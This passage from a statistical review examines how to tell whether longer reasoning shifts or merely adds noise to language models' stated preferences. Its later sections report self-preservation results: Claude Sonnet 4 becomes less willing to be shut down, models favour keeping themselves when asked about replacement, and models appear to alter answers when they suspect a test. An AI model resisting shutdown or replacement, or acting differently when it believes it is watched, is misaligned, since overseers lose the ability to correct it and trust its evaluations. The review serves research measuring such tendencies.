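With one trace per item, the researcher also can't tell whether items shifted by different amounts or the traces varied. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* for a fixed grid of tasks and planned runs. One run per task can give exactly the right average, but the researcher can't show how precise it is, because a single run doesn't show whether the task's other runs would have agreed.

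They propose repeating a random subset of tasks. For 880 coding tasks and a budget of 1,100 outputs, they ran every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. Compared with spreading the same number of outputs at random, their method gave narrower intervals on average for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. A preference study with several hundred items could do the same at each budget.

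Other methods give more traces to the items that vary most. Under Neyman allocation, a rule from survey sampling, each item gets traces in proportion to its SD, so a yes-or-no item at 50% would get about 2.3 times as many as one at 95%. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) points out that the SDs are unknown at first, and estimating them uses up part of the same budget. Another risk with preferences is that a naive rule would stop sampling any item on which every pilot trace agrees, because its estimated SD is zero, even though longer reasoning might change the preference.

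The two budgets don't need equal numbers of traces. If a high-budget trace takes nine times as much compute as a low-budget one, and answers vary about as much at both budgets, the most compute-efficient way to compare average answers is to sample three low-budget traces for every high-budget one. Entropy comparisons are an exception because unequal sample sizes bias them.

### Items that belong together

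Three paraphrases of one question provide less information than three independent questions, because an argument in the longer traces that shifts the answers to one paraphrase will probably shift the answers to the others. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each group of related questions, and found that they were about three times as large as ordinary standard errors on one reading test.

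The factor used to discount repeated runs of one prompt also applies when planning for grouped items. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. It equals 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is now the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between them. If the 50 items in the example are ten scenarios in five versions each, and the true shifts within a scenario correlate at 0.5, the design effect is 3. This triples the contribution of the item variance ω² and raises the smallest detectable shift from 7.8 to 11.5 points.

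Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this kind of planning on real results, which Miller had not done. For 100 maths problems, the SD of the score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when they came from only ten templates. The correlation was 0.74 within a template, but only about 0.04 among coding tasks that shared a software repository. Paraphrases of a preference question are probably more like the maths templates, but a pilot is needed to confirm this.

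Qiu also found that the simple formula underpredicted the growth in SD by 13 to 21% on the maths problems. The comparison sample had used up much of a limited pool of templates, which made it more precise than the formula assumes. Adding the pool's size to the formula removed most of the error.

Uncertainty estimates can be badly wrong when there are very few groups. A cluster bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling whole groups. On coding tasks from two repositories, Qiu's nominal 95% intervals from this method contained the true score only 53% of the time, and with one repository they never did. A study with dozens of paraphrases of three questions has only three groups, so it has nearly the same problem however many traces it samples.

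### Error bars for small samples

The usual 95% interval for a share is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on averages of large samples being approximately normally distributed (the central limit theorem). If all 30 traces accept, this interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if declining were impossible. If 27 accept, it runs from 79% to 101%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, wrote partly in response to Miller's reliance on this method. In their simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and they did worse with fewer. Bootstrap intervals had the same fault. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which perform well in small samples. For *n* traces with observed share p̂, the Wilson interval is

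[p̂ + z²/(2*n*) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n* + z²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + z²/*n*), with z = 1.96.

The 95% Wilson interval is 89% to 100% when all 30 traces end in acceptance and 74% to 97% when 27 do. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least its stated coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

To compare two budgets on one item, the Bayesian method draws many plausible acceptance rates for each budget. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, it draws them from a beta distribution with parameters 1 + acceptances and 1 + declines. The researcher subtracts each low-budget draw from a high-budget one and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Bowyer and colleagues also provide versions for grouped questions and for two models that answer the same questions. Their main simulations drew the true rates from the same prior that the Bayesian method assumed,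 which favours that method. When they repeated the tests with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal-approximation intervals.

When both budgets use the same items, researchers should analyse the difference between budgets on each item instead of comparing two overall percentages. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns that treating the two sets of scores as independent overstates the sampling error and so hides real differences. Only the items are paired, because the seventh low-budget trace, for example, has no connection with the seventh high-budget trace.

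### Many tests and repeated looks

If a researcher tests 50 items separately at the 5% level and reasoning changes none of them, there is a 92% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. Holm's method is a simple correction that compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the next smallest with 0.05/49, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. At the strictest threshold, detecting a move from 50% to 70% takes about 196 traces per budget instead of 90. One main test of the average shift, chosen in advance, avoids this increase, and the item-level tests can then supplement it.

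Checking the results as they come in has a similar effect. A researcher who tests after each tenth of the data and stops at the first significant result has about a 19% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value, however many there are. *CELEUS* (2026) builds such intervals from e-processes, which work much like the betting stakes in the stopping rule for majority votes. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones at the same sample size, so a researcher who won't stop early is better off with ordinary ones.

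*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes another method, which stops collecting data when a Bayesian interval is narrower than a chosen width or when more data barely narrow it. Across nine tests with about 2,000 planned trials each, the method would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the trials, with scores that differed from the full results by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

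Those savings would be smaller for a single preference item near an even split. The default setting requires a 97% interval no more than 5 points wide, which would take almost 1,900 traces for such an item, so the fallback rule would usually end the sampling first. For ratings, the method targets the most common category, which can become clear long before the spread does. A preference study that uses the method should set its own stopping criteria for the mean and the SD.

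### How to claim that nothing changed

A nonsignificant result may only mean that the sample was small. If a model accepts in 15 of 30 traces at both budgets, the observed shift is zero, but a 90% interval runs from about −21 to +21 percentage points. No test can show that a shift is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* notes, but a test can show that any shift is smaller than an amount that would matter.

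Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets out the standard procedure, called two one-sided tests. The researcher chooses a margin *m* beforehand, then tests whether the shift is above −*m* and whether it is below +*m*. Passing both tests at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% interval that lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*. If the true shift is zero and the model accepts with probability *p*, a study with 80% power needs

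*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

traces per budget. At an even split, that is about 430 for a margin of 10 points and 1,710 for 5 points. A small true shift raises these numbers, because it leaves less room inside the margin. For a claim about items in general, the study with 50 items and 30 traces per budget could support a margin of about 8 points.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, checked 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found that none came with a numerical margin set in advance. Singh also publishes tables of required sample sizes, but the formula behind them uses 0.84 where the one above uses 1.28. Both one-sided tests have to pass, so when the true difference is zero, Singh's sample sizes give about 60% power instead of the stated 80%. One comparison that Singh lists as needing 2,730 items would need about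 3,780 to reach 80% power.

Singh's data also show that an average can hide changes in opposite directions. Two compressed versions of one model had maths scores only 0.58 points apart, yet 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong between them and 8.5% went from wrong to right. In a preference study, counting changed answers isn't enough to detect such cancelling, because two traces from the same budget often disagree. The corrected estimate of ω is a better measure and should accompany any claim that the average didn't change.

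The equivalence margin should be justified. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the gaps between its better and worse groups of models were 30 to 48 points. For shutdown questions, 5 points would be well below the 13-point fall reported for Claude Sonnet 4. A shift can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models' accuracy on puzzles in English and Korean. All 12 passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin, although a separate test found a small but significant difference for four of them.

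A claim that spread is unchanged needs its own margin, such as an SD at the high budget between 0.8 and 1.25 times the SD at the low budget. If the ratings are roughly normal and the true ratio is 1, showing that the SD is within this margin takes about 170 traces per budget.

### An analysis plan

The following plan assumes a comparison of two reasoning budgets.

1. **State the claim.** Decide whether it covers the chosen items or a wider class of questions. Name one main measure of shift and one of spread, the smallest shift worth detecting, and the margins for claiming no change.
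2. **Write the items.** Include items that the model initially accepts and items that it initially declines, and keep ratings away from the ends of the scale. Treat paraphrases of one question as a group.
3. **Run a pilot.** Twenty questions with ten traces at each budget will give rough values for σ, ω and the correlation within groups. A pilot this small estimates ω poorly, so plan with a pessimistic value. Check as well that the higher budget produces longer traces.
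4. **Set the sample size.** Put the pilot values into the formulas above. If the smallest detectable shift is larger than the one that matters, add questions before adding traces. If that costs too much, narrow the claim.
5. **Fix the rules.** Write down how the script will read answers, how to treat refusals and unfinished traces, and when sampling will stop. Keep the pilot data out of the main test.
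6. **Collect the data in random order,** with both budgets mixed together and each item's options in both orders.
7. **Test for a shift.** Average over wordings and option orders to get one difference per question, then calculate the mean difference and its interval across questions. For fewer than about 30 questions, use a t-distribution or a Bayesian model.
8. **Test for added variance.** For ratings, calculate the log of the SD ratio for each item and average it across questions. For yes-or-no items, fit the latent model to all the counts and estimate the noise ratio together with the shift in leaning.
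9. **Run the equivalence tests.** A directed shift without added variance requires a shift whose interval excludes zero and an SD ratio whose interval lies within its margin. Added variance without a shift requires the reverse. If an interval includes no change but extends past the margin, report that part of the result as undecided.
10. **Look at individual items** with Holm's correction, and report ω with its interval.
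11. **Publish the counts** for every item, wording, option order and budget, along with the missing answers and realised tokens.

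## Does longer reasoning make answers more variable?

Whether longer reasoning makes answers more variable depends on what makes it longer. Answers varied more when researchers forced models to keep reasoning by adding "Wait", and also among runs that happened to be long. When researchers requested a larger reasoning budget, answers usually varied slightly less. Nearly all of these measurements concern correctness in maths, science or coding, and nearly all come from models released in 2025.

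### Forcing a model to continue

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested three small open models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) that had learned to reason from the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They lengthened the models' reasoning traces on three sets of maths problems by adding "Wait" each time a model tried to stop.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the smallest model used 385 thinking tokens on average without intervention and answered 82.2% correctly. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other two models, and on all three problem sets.

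The researchers also sampled several answers after each "Wait" and calculated their entropy. For the same model on GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the traces grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, a harder set, it rose from 0.02 at 2,657 tokens to 0.12 at 4,983, and accuracy improved by 1.5 points. By 16,109 tokens, entropy had reached 3.0 and accuracy had fallen to 78.3%, below the 83.2% the model scored without any "Wait".

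In one published example, a model was asked for the profit on a renovated house. It correctly answered $70,000 both without interruption and after about 5,000 tokens, but after about 12,000 tokens it answered with a loss of $10,000.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a version in which every trace had to be an exact length, and accuracy again fell at large budgets. But some of that fall may come from cutting traces off partway through a step. In their example, a model simplifying √242 had found the right answer, 11√2, and kept rechecking it. The trace hit its limit at the unfinished line "242 = 2 \*", and the model answered 2.

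### How scatter alone can raise a score

Ghosal and colleagues argue that the early gains are largely an illusion, because added variance alone can make a score rise and then fall. They show this with a simple model in which answers lie along a line. The answers follow a bell curve with centre μ_π and standard deviation σ_π, and the reward for an answer follows another bell curve with centre μ_r and standard deviation σ_r. The average reward is

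E[reward] = 1/√(2πV) × exp(−*d*²/(2V)),

where V = σ_r² + σ_π², and *d* is the distance between the two centres.

As the answers spread, the exponential grows because more of them land near the best answer, while the fraction in front shrinks because more of them also land far from it. Setting the derivative with respect to V to zero gives a maximum at V = *d*². Extra scatter therefore helps at first and then hurts if the centre of the answers is further than σ_r from the best answer. If the centre is closer, any extra scatter hurts.

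The table gives the average reward as a percentage of the highest possible reward, with σ_r = 1.

| SD of the answers | Centre is 3 away from the best answer | Centre is on the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 89% |
| 1 | 7% | 71% |
| 2 | 18% | 45% |
| 2.8 | 20% | 34% |
| 5 | 16% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |

In the middle column, the score rises from 2% to 20% and then halves, although the centre stays the same. This can also happen on a preference scale. Suppose a model's leaning on the seven-point shutdown question varies around 4 from run to run, and each answer is that leaning rounded to the nearest whole number. The share of runs that answer 6 is 0.1% when the SD is 0.5, 6% when it is 1, 12% when it is 2 and 9% when it is 4. A researcher who tracked only that share would report that the model's preference for 6 grew and then shrank, although its average preference had not changed.

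The scatter model explains the GSM8K results less convincingly. Scatter can raise the score only on questions where the centre is well off target, and even there the score can't exceed 61% of the maximum. A language model that starts at 82% must already be on target for most questions, and scatter would lower its score on those. For scatter alone to lift the average to 87%, the gains on the few remaining questions would have to outweigh all those losses. Answers to maths problems also don't lie on a line where being close to the target earns partial credit.

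Checking whether each question's most common answer changes from wrong to right would separate real improvement from the illusion created by scatter. Scatter alone can't cause that change, because the most common answer stays the same if the centre does. But Ghosal and colleagues report averages over all questions, which don't show whether it happened. Some improvement is probably real, since Zhou and colleagues found that maths traces still running gained accuracy even while the usual accuracy curve fell.

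### What the entropy covers

The formula that Ghosal and colleagues use is

E[−log π(*y* | *z*, *x*)],

where *x* is the prompt, *z* is the trace so far, and *y* is the answer sampled after it. Because the trace comes after the bar, this is the entropy within traces from the earlier section on entropy. It measures how undecided the model is after writing a particular trace, and leaves out any disagreement between traces. Total entropy can't be lower than the within-trace part, so answers after many "Waits" must be at least that scattered overall. But the total may have grown by much less than a factor of twelve, because the 385-token traces could already have disagreed with one another.

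The reported entropy probably includes variation in the wording of responses as well as in the final answers. On MATH-500, the model had an entropy of 3.0 while answering 78.3% of problems correctly. With 78% of the probability on the right answer, the other 22% would have to be spread evenly over about 90,000 wrong answers to reach 3.0 nats. Even if the logarithms are base 2, it would take more than a thousand. Some of the increase in entropy may therefore come from the model explaining the same answer in different ways.

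It is also unclear how closely forced traces resemble ordinary long ones. A model would rarely write 16,000 tokens by itself on a problem that normally takes 385.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied traces that became long without being forced. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail by making the same mistake every time or by doing something different on each run. To find out, they split the error on each question into two parts:

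error = bias² + variance.

Bias² measures how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error, summed over all questions.

It is 0 if every error is perfectly repeatable and 1 if the average answer is correct and all the error comes from scatter.

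The researchers used several versions of this split and found similar trends with each. The simplest uses the Brier score, which represents an answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. The table applies it to an invented question with two options.

| Share of runs that are correct | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
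| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

With two options, error-incoherence equals the share of correct answers, so a model that is right 99% of the time scores 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. With more options, error-incoherence also depends on whether the wrong answers agree. If a model is right 40% of the time, it scores 0.4 when all the wrong answers are the same and 0.6 when they are spread evenly over three options.

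Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks were GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairing real software) and questions about AI safety. They took at least 30 samples per question, which gave stable averages over a set of questions but not necessarily for a single question.

On GPQA and MMLU, those 30 samples came from three runs with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt. The variance therefore includes both the effect of changing the prompt and the randomness between runs. In a preference study, it would be better to measure the two separately.

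### Long traces and large budgets

Error-incoherence was higher on questions with longer reasoning and on software tasks with more actions. But harder questions tend to lead to longer reasoning, and accuracy was lower on them, so difficulty could explain the pattern.

To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each GPQA question's runs at their median length. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in both halves. Splitting SWE-bench runs by the number of actions gave a similar result.

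Answers can become more scattered while average accuracy stays the same. Suppose there are two questions with two options each. Short traces are correct 100% of the time on the first and 40% on the second, while long traces are correct 80% and 60% of the time. Average accuracy is 70% for both lengths, but error-incoherence rises from 0.40 to 0.67 because long traces disagree with one another on both questions, while short traces disagree only on the second.

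The median split removes differences between questions, but it can't show that length causes the scatter. Suppose the model finds a shortcut in 20 of 30 traces, finishes quickly and gives the same answer each time. In the other ten it misses the shortcut, writes for much longer and ends up guessing. The long half will be more scattered, but making the model continue the quick traces might not change any of their answers. On some questions, a short argument may be able to support only one answer, while a long one can make several look plausible. The pattern would then reflect the questions more than the model.

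Requested reasoning budgets give better evidence than natural trace length about whether longer reasoning causes more variable answers. On GPQA, larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This reduction was much smaller than the increase in error-incoherence from naturally short to naturally long traces.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets may help models backtrack and correct their mistakes. They looked for signs of this in Qwen3's traces by counting how often "Wait" appeared relative to trace length. This rate had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, but on MMLU, questions with a higher rate had higher error-incoherence.

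The exception for Sonnet 4 is relevant to preferences because its stated willingness to be turned off fell with longer reasoning. Larger budgets did not make its answers to GPQA's science questions more consistent, so the GPQA results don't give even a small reason to doubt that noise explained the fall.

### Did variance rise, or did bias fall?

Error-incoherence can rise while answers become less variable, provided that bias shrinks faster than variance. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, give a model of reasoning in which this happens easily. At each step, the model moves its current belief part of the way toward the right answer and adds some random error:

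new error = (1 − γα) × old error − γε.

Here γ is the size of the step, α is how well the step targets the problem, and ε is noise with variance σ².

Suppose the belief starts 2 units away from the right answer, with γ = 0.2, α = 1 and σ = 1.

| Steps | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.64 | 0.07 | 1.70 | 4% |
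| 5 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 70% |
| 15 | 0.005 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 96% |

Between steps 5 and 15, the variance hardly changes, but its share of the error rises from 19% to 96% because the bias shrinks. The reasoning is getting closer to the right answer, which the last column alone doesn't show. Jin and colleagues use their model to argue that error should eventually rise again as noise accumulates, although it never does with the constant values in this example. Their equations are a theory of why reasoning can fail, so they don't establish how fast bias and variance change in real traces.

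Falling bias does not account for the main findings about length in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Variance equals error-incoherence times total error, so if both rise, variance must have risen too. Both rose when Hägele and colleagues compared GPQA questions by length. Their separate plots confirm that variance rose and show that bias rose too, but more slowly. In the median split, error-incoherence rose at about the same accuracy, which also points to more variance. With larger budgets, both error-incoherence and error fell for most models, so their answers became less variable.

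The difference between error-incoherence and variance matters more when comparing small and large models. On the hardest MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had less bias and less variance than smaller ones, but bias fell faster with size, so error-incoherence tended to rise. On easy questions, error-incoherence fell as models got larger.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) argues that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by the word. In RobertM's example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent despite making almost no errors. The measure would also rate a broken model as perfectly coherent if it gave every question the same answer. RobertM rejects the paper's conclusions about future superintelligent systems as well, but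 accepts that the paper could fairly have reported that incoherence rises with task length.

One of the paper's authors replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name. *The Hot Mess of AI* originally used "incoherence" in its abstract, and the revised version uses "error-incoherence". In a longer reply, co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the measure. He wrote that it describes what kind of errors a model makes, separately from how many. He said error-incoherence has an "extremely robust" relationship with task length and a complex one with model size.

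That defence is reasonable if the aim is to predict what a failure will look like. But the variance is more useful for judging whether longer reasoning makes answers more variable, and reporting it would have avoided much of the argument.

Mistakes can be consistent, as in the maths problems where a wrong answer won the majority vote. So the result about length doesn't follow just from harder tasks causing more mistakes, though some readers thought it was obvious for that reason. Whether the extra mistakes on hard questions agree with one another has to be measured.

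According to another comment under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so even a perfect player would vary from run to run. Similarly, a model that is indifferent between two options has no reason to choose the same one every time. If it picks each in half its runs, the variance may accurately reflect its indifference.

### Averaging many runs

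Hägele and colleagues also measured how much averaging reduces variance. They collected 320 samples from o4-mini for every GPQA question, each giving a probability for every option. They averaged these probabilities within groups of *E* samples and compared ten non-overlapping groups, so *E* could be at most 32.

When *E* runs were averaged, variance fell in proportion to 1/*E* and bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance both start at 0.20, error-incoherence is 50% for single runs. With groups of 32, variance is 0.20/32, or about 0.006, and error-incoherence is 3%. The averages are more stable, but each run is as variable as before.

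This matches what statistical theory predicts for independent runs, so it is more a check on the method than a discovery about o4-mini.

Ghosal and colleagues reached a similar practical conclusion when they tested voting across traces. On GSM8K, using about 16,000 tokens on one trace extended with "Wait" lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 11.8 points compared with a normal trace. Using the same number of tokens on several independent traces and taking the most common answer raised it by 10.1 points.

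### What this means for preferences

Measuring bias requires a target answer, which preference questions lack. For their multiple-choice safety questions, Hägele and colleagues used the answer the question writers had labelled as aligned as the target. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on questions about survival instinct, for example. However, the researchers left out question sets without a noticeable trend, so the published plots probably make the pattern look more general than it was.

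With two options, this measure, like a single yes-or-no percentage, can't distinguish a shift in the model's leaning from added noise. Suppose "accept" is the aligned answer, and acceptance falls from 84% to 69%. The Brier version of error-incoherence on that question then falls from 0.84 to 0.69, whether the model's leaning moved or its noise doubled. If the noise doubled, a measure meant to capture inconsistency would fall because of added noise.

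The trend across safety questions could also arise if reasoning length had no effect. A model might give the same unaligned answer every time to one question and split evenly on another, which would give an error-incoherence of 0 on the first and 0.5 on the second. If it reasons for longer when the considerations are balanced, longer reasoning will correlate with higher error-incoherence.

When Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it switched between the two options on almost every sample. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest, so it isn't typical.

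They also removed the answer options from the safety questions and let the models reply freely. An embedding model turned each final answer, without its trace, into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. They measured variance as the average squared distance of the 30 answers from their mean. With a few exceptions, questions that drew longer reasoning had more varied answers.

This comparison is the closest either paper comes to measuring how much preferences vary, and it is weak evidence that longer reasoning makes them vary more. It compares different questions, and some questions may lead to both longer reasoning and more varied answers. Embeddings also depend on wording and detail, so two answers that make the same choice in different words would add to the variance. Variance also has no direction, so it can't show whether preferences shifted.

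Hägele and colleagues did this work in the summer of 2025, and newer models may behave differently. Experiments on economic choices, covered in the next section, suggest that models answer more consistently when they reason.

A preference study can still use the bias-variance split if it takes the average low-budget answer as the reference point. The mean squared distance of the high-budget answers from that point equals the square of the shift in the mean plus the variance of the high-budget answers. The table shows this split for the invented results on the seven-point shutdown scale, where the low-budget mean was 4.0.

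| Result | Shift² | Variance | Total | Variance as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low budget | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| High budget, directed shift | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| High budget, added dispersion | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 100% |
| High budget, split | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 100% |

The share is 100% at the low budget and stays there when the variance triples or quadruples, so it can't detect added variance. The shift and variance columns show both changes. With real samples, chance differences between the two means also add to the squared shift, so a researcher should report the signed shift and its interval alongside the two variances.

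## Does longer reasoning move stated preferences in one direction?

The experiments so far don't show that longer reasoning moves models' stated preferences in one direction. Claude Sonnet 4 became less willing to be turned off as it reasoned longer, while OpenAI's o3 became slightly more willing. In a test about replacing AI systems, more reasoning usually made a model's advice depend less on which system it was playing. Most of these experiments can't fully separate a shift from added noise.

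### Claude Sonnet 4 and being turned off

Claude Sonnet 4's stated willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47% of responses on a set of multiple-choice questions about survival. In one question, a developer has built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model. The model must choose between saying it is okay with that and saying it is not.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* gave Claude models reasoning budgets from zero, with thinking switched off, up to 16,384 tokens. It ran each budget three times and averaged the answers over all the questions. The prompts also used keywords to control the length of reasoning, from "don't think" to "ultrathink", so the wording may have caused some of the fall.

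On the same questions, o3's willingness rose from 72% to 76% as its reasoning got longer, while DeepSeek-R1's stayed at 71 to 72%. Sonnet 4 was the only model whose willingness fell consistently.

The survival questions were one of 15 sets about AI safety, and the researchers focused on them because their trends were clear. Most trends in the other sets were weak or noisy. Picking the clearest of 15 results tends to exaggerate the size of the effect, so repeating the experiment with new questions would be a fairer test.

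Part of the fall may also come from switching reasoning on rather than making it longer. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation, but with the largest reasoning budget it often described a reluctance to stop operating. Several models' scores on questions about whether they would accept changes to their goals dropped when reasoning was switched on, then mostly levelled off as the reasoning got longer.

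Having only two answers to choose from may make mild reluctance look like refusal. In a published example, Sonnet 4 wrote in its long response that a better assistant would be the better outcome, but it also reported "a subtle reluctance" and picked "not okay" as the more honest way to convey it. On a seven-point scale, the same reluctance might have moved its answer only from 1 to 3. Macar and colleagues' resampling experiment is another reason for caution, because removing a model's statements about its own survival barely changed what it did.

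### Could noise explain the fall?

If the 60% and 47% described a single question, added noise would be a poor explanation for the drop. In the latent model, symmetric noise can move the share toward 50% but not past it. Even a fall to 51% would require the noise to grow tenfold.

The crossing below 50% is weak evidence, because 47% is only three points under. Telling 47% apart from 50% takes about 2,200 independent runs, roughly ten times as many as are needed at each budget to detect the fall from 60% to 47%. A sample large enough to detect the fall could easily be too small to confirm the crossing.

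The published figures are also averages over many questions, so very different changes on individual questions can produce the same figure. In the invented example below, the model usually accepts on three quarters of the questions and almost never accepts on the rest.

| Share that accepts | Three quarters of questions | Remaining quarter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 80% | 0% | 60% |
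| Long reasoning, noise tripled | 61% | 5% | 47% |
| Long reasoning, every leaning shifted equally | 63% | 0% | 47% |

Tripling the noise reproduces the reported fall exactly, without changing any preference. The average would also fall to 47% if one question in six dropped from 80% to 2% and the others stayed the same. In that case, longer reasoning would have changed the model's preference about a particular kind of shutdown but not its general attitude.

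The questions that the model almost always declines could serve as mirror items to distinguish these cases. Three answers per question are too few to identify those questions reliably, but another 20 short-reasoning runs per question would be enough for a first look.

A directed shift still seems more likely for Sonnet 4, since noise would explain the result only if it increased a lot and the mix of questions was uneven. The rise for o3 also doesn't look like added noise, which would normally have pulled 72% down toward 50%. The rise could reflect either a stronger leaning toward accepting or less noise.

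### Advice about replacing an AI system

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) measures self-preservation through models' recommendations rather than by asking them about it directly. Its Two-role Benchmark for Self-Preservation shows a model test scores for two AI systems and asks whether a company should keep its current system or switch. The model answers once as the deployed system and once as the candidate to replace it. It sees the same scores in both roles, and the candidate is better on average by up to 5 points.

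A model shows self-preservation on a scenario if it recommends keeping the current system when it plays that system, but recommends switching when it plays the candidate replacement. Across 1,000 scenarios, the rate of this reversal ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast. The researchers compared different amounts of reasoning in three cases.

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
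|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% at low effort, 54.8% at medium | 37.9% at high effort |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% with reasoning off | 41.6% with reasoning on |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.6% for the Instruct version | 33.2% for the Thinking version |

Only the gpt-oss-20b comparison varies the amount of reasoning while keeping it switched on. The two Qwen3-30B versions were trained differently, which could explain some of the gap between them. DeepSeek-V3.2 is an exception to the pattern, with a reversal rate of 39.9% without reasoning and 44.2% for a reasoning variant.

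The Thinking version's rate had a standard deviation of 14.9 points across five runs. If each run covered all 1,000 scenarios, independent sampling would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. Something shared by all the answers within a run must have differed between runs, so each run is much less precise than 1,000 independent answers would be. This variation is still too small to explain the 43-point gap between the two versions.

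### Less bias or more noise?

A model that ignored its role and answered at random would show self-preservation on 25% of scenarios. If the reversal rate falls from 70% toward 25%, the model may have become less biased or its answers may have become more random, and the rate alone can't show which.

Random answers would also produce many reversals in the opposite direction, where the model recommends against its own role both times. Migliarini and colleagues give the full breakdown for Qwen3-30B.

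| Recommendations in the two roles | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Switch in both | 22.5% | 63.3% |
| Keep in both | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Self-preservation | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| Against its own role in both | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Adding the rows shows that, as the deployed system, the Instruct version recommended keeping itself in 77% of scenarios and the Thinking version in 36%. As the candidate, they recommended switching in 99% and 97%. Added noise would normally pull both shares toward 50%, but the share for keeping the deployed system fell well below 50% and the share for switching hardly changed. The difference between the versions is therefore mostly a directed shift in the advice they give as the deployed system.

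The same breakdown for gpt-oss-20b matches its medium-effort result, and the model recommended against its own role both times in only 0.9% of scenarios. Breakdowns at low and high effort would show whether the model's drop in reversals also reflects a shift in preference.

A better summary is the self-preservation rate minus the rate of opposite reversals, because random reversals cancel on average. This difference is 76.5 points for the Instruct version and 32.2 for the Thinking version. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it is −20 points, because it recommended against its own role in 23.7% of scenarios. A model with a low self-preservation rate can still have a strong bias the other way. In a separate test with real benchmark scores, Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores.

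### Did the models recognise the test?

More reasoning may reduce self-preservation because the model compares the scores more carefully, or because it infers the purpose of the test. Migliarini and colleagues say they can't tell which. In some traces, the model explicitly raised the possibility of a test, and in one it suggested that the question might be a trick because the new system scored higher on everything.

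Telling the model "This is an evaluation" lowered the Thinking version's rate from 33.2% to 19.7%, while the Instruct version's rate rose slightly, from 76.6% to 78.7%. This is consistent with a reasoning model changing its answer when told it is being tested. However, the 13.5-point drop is smaller than the standard deviation across the Thinking version's runs.

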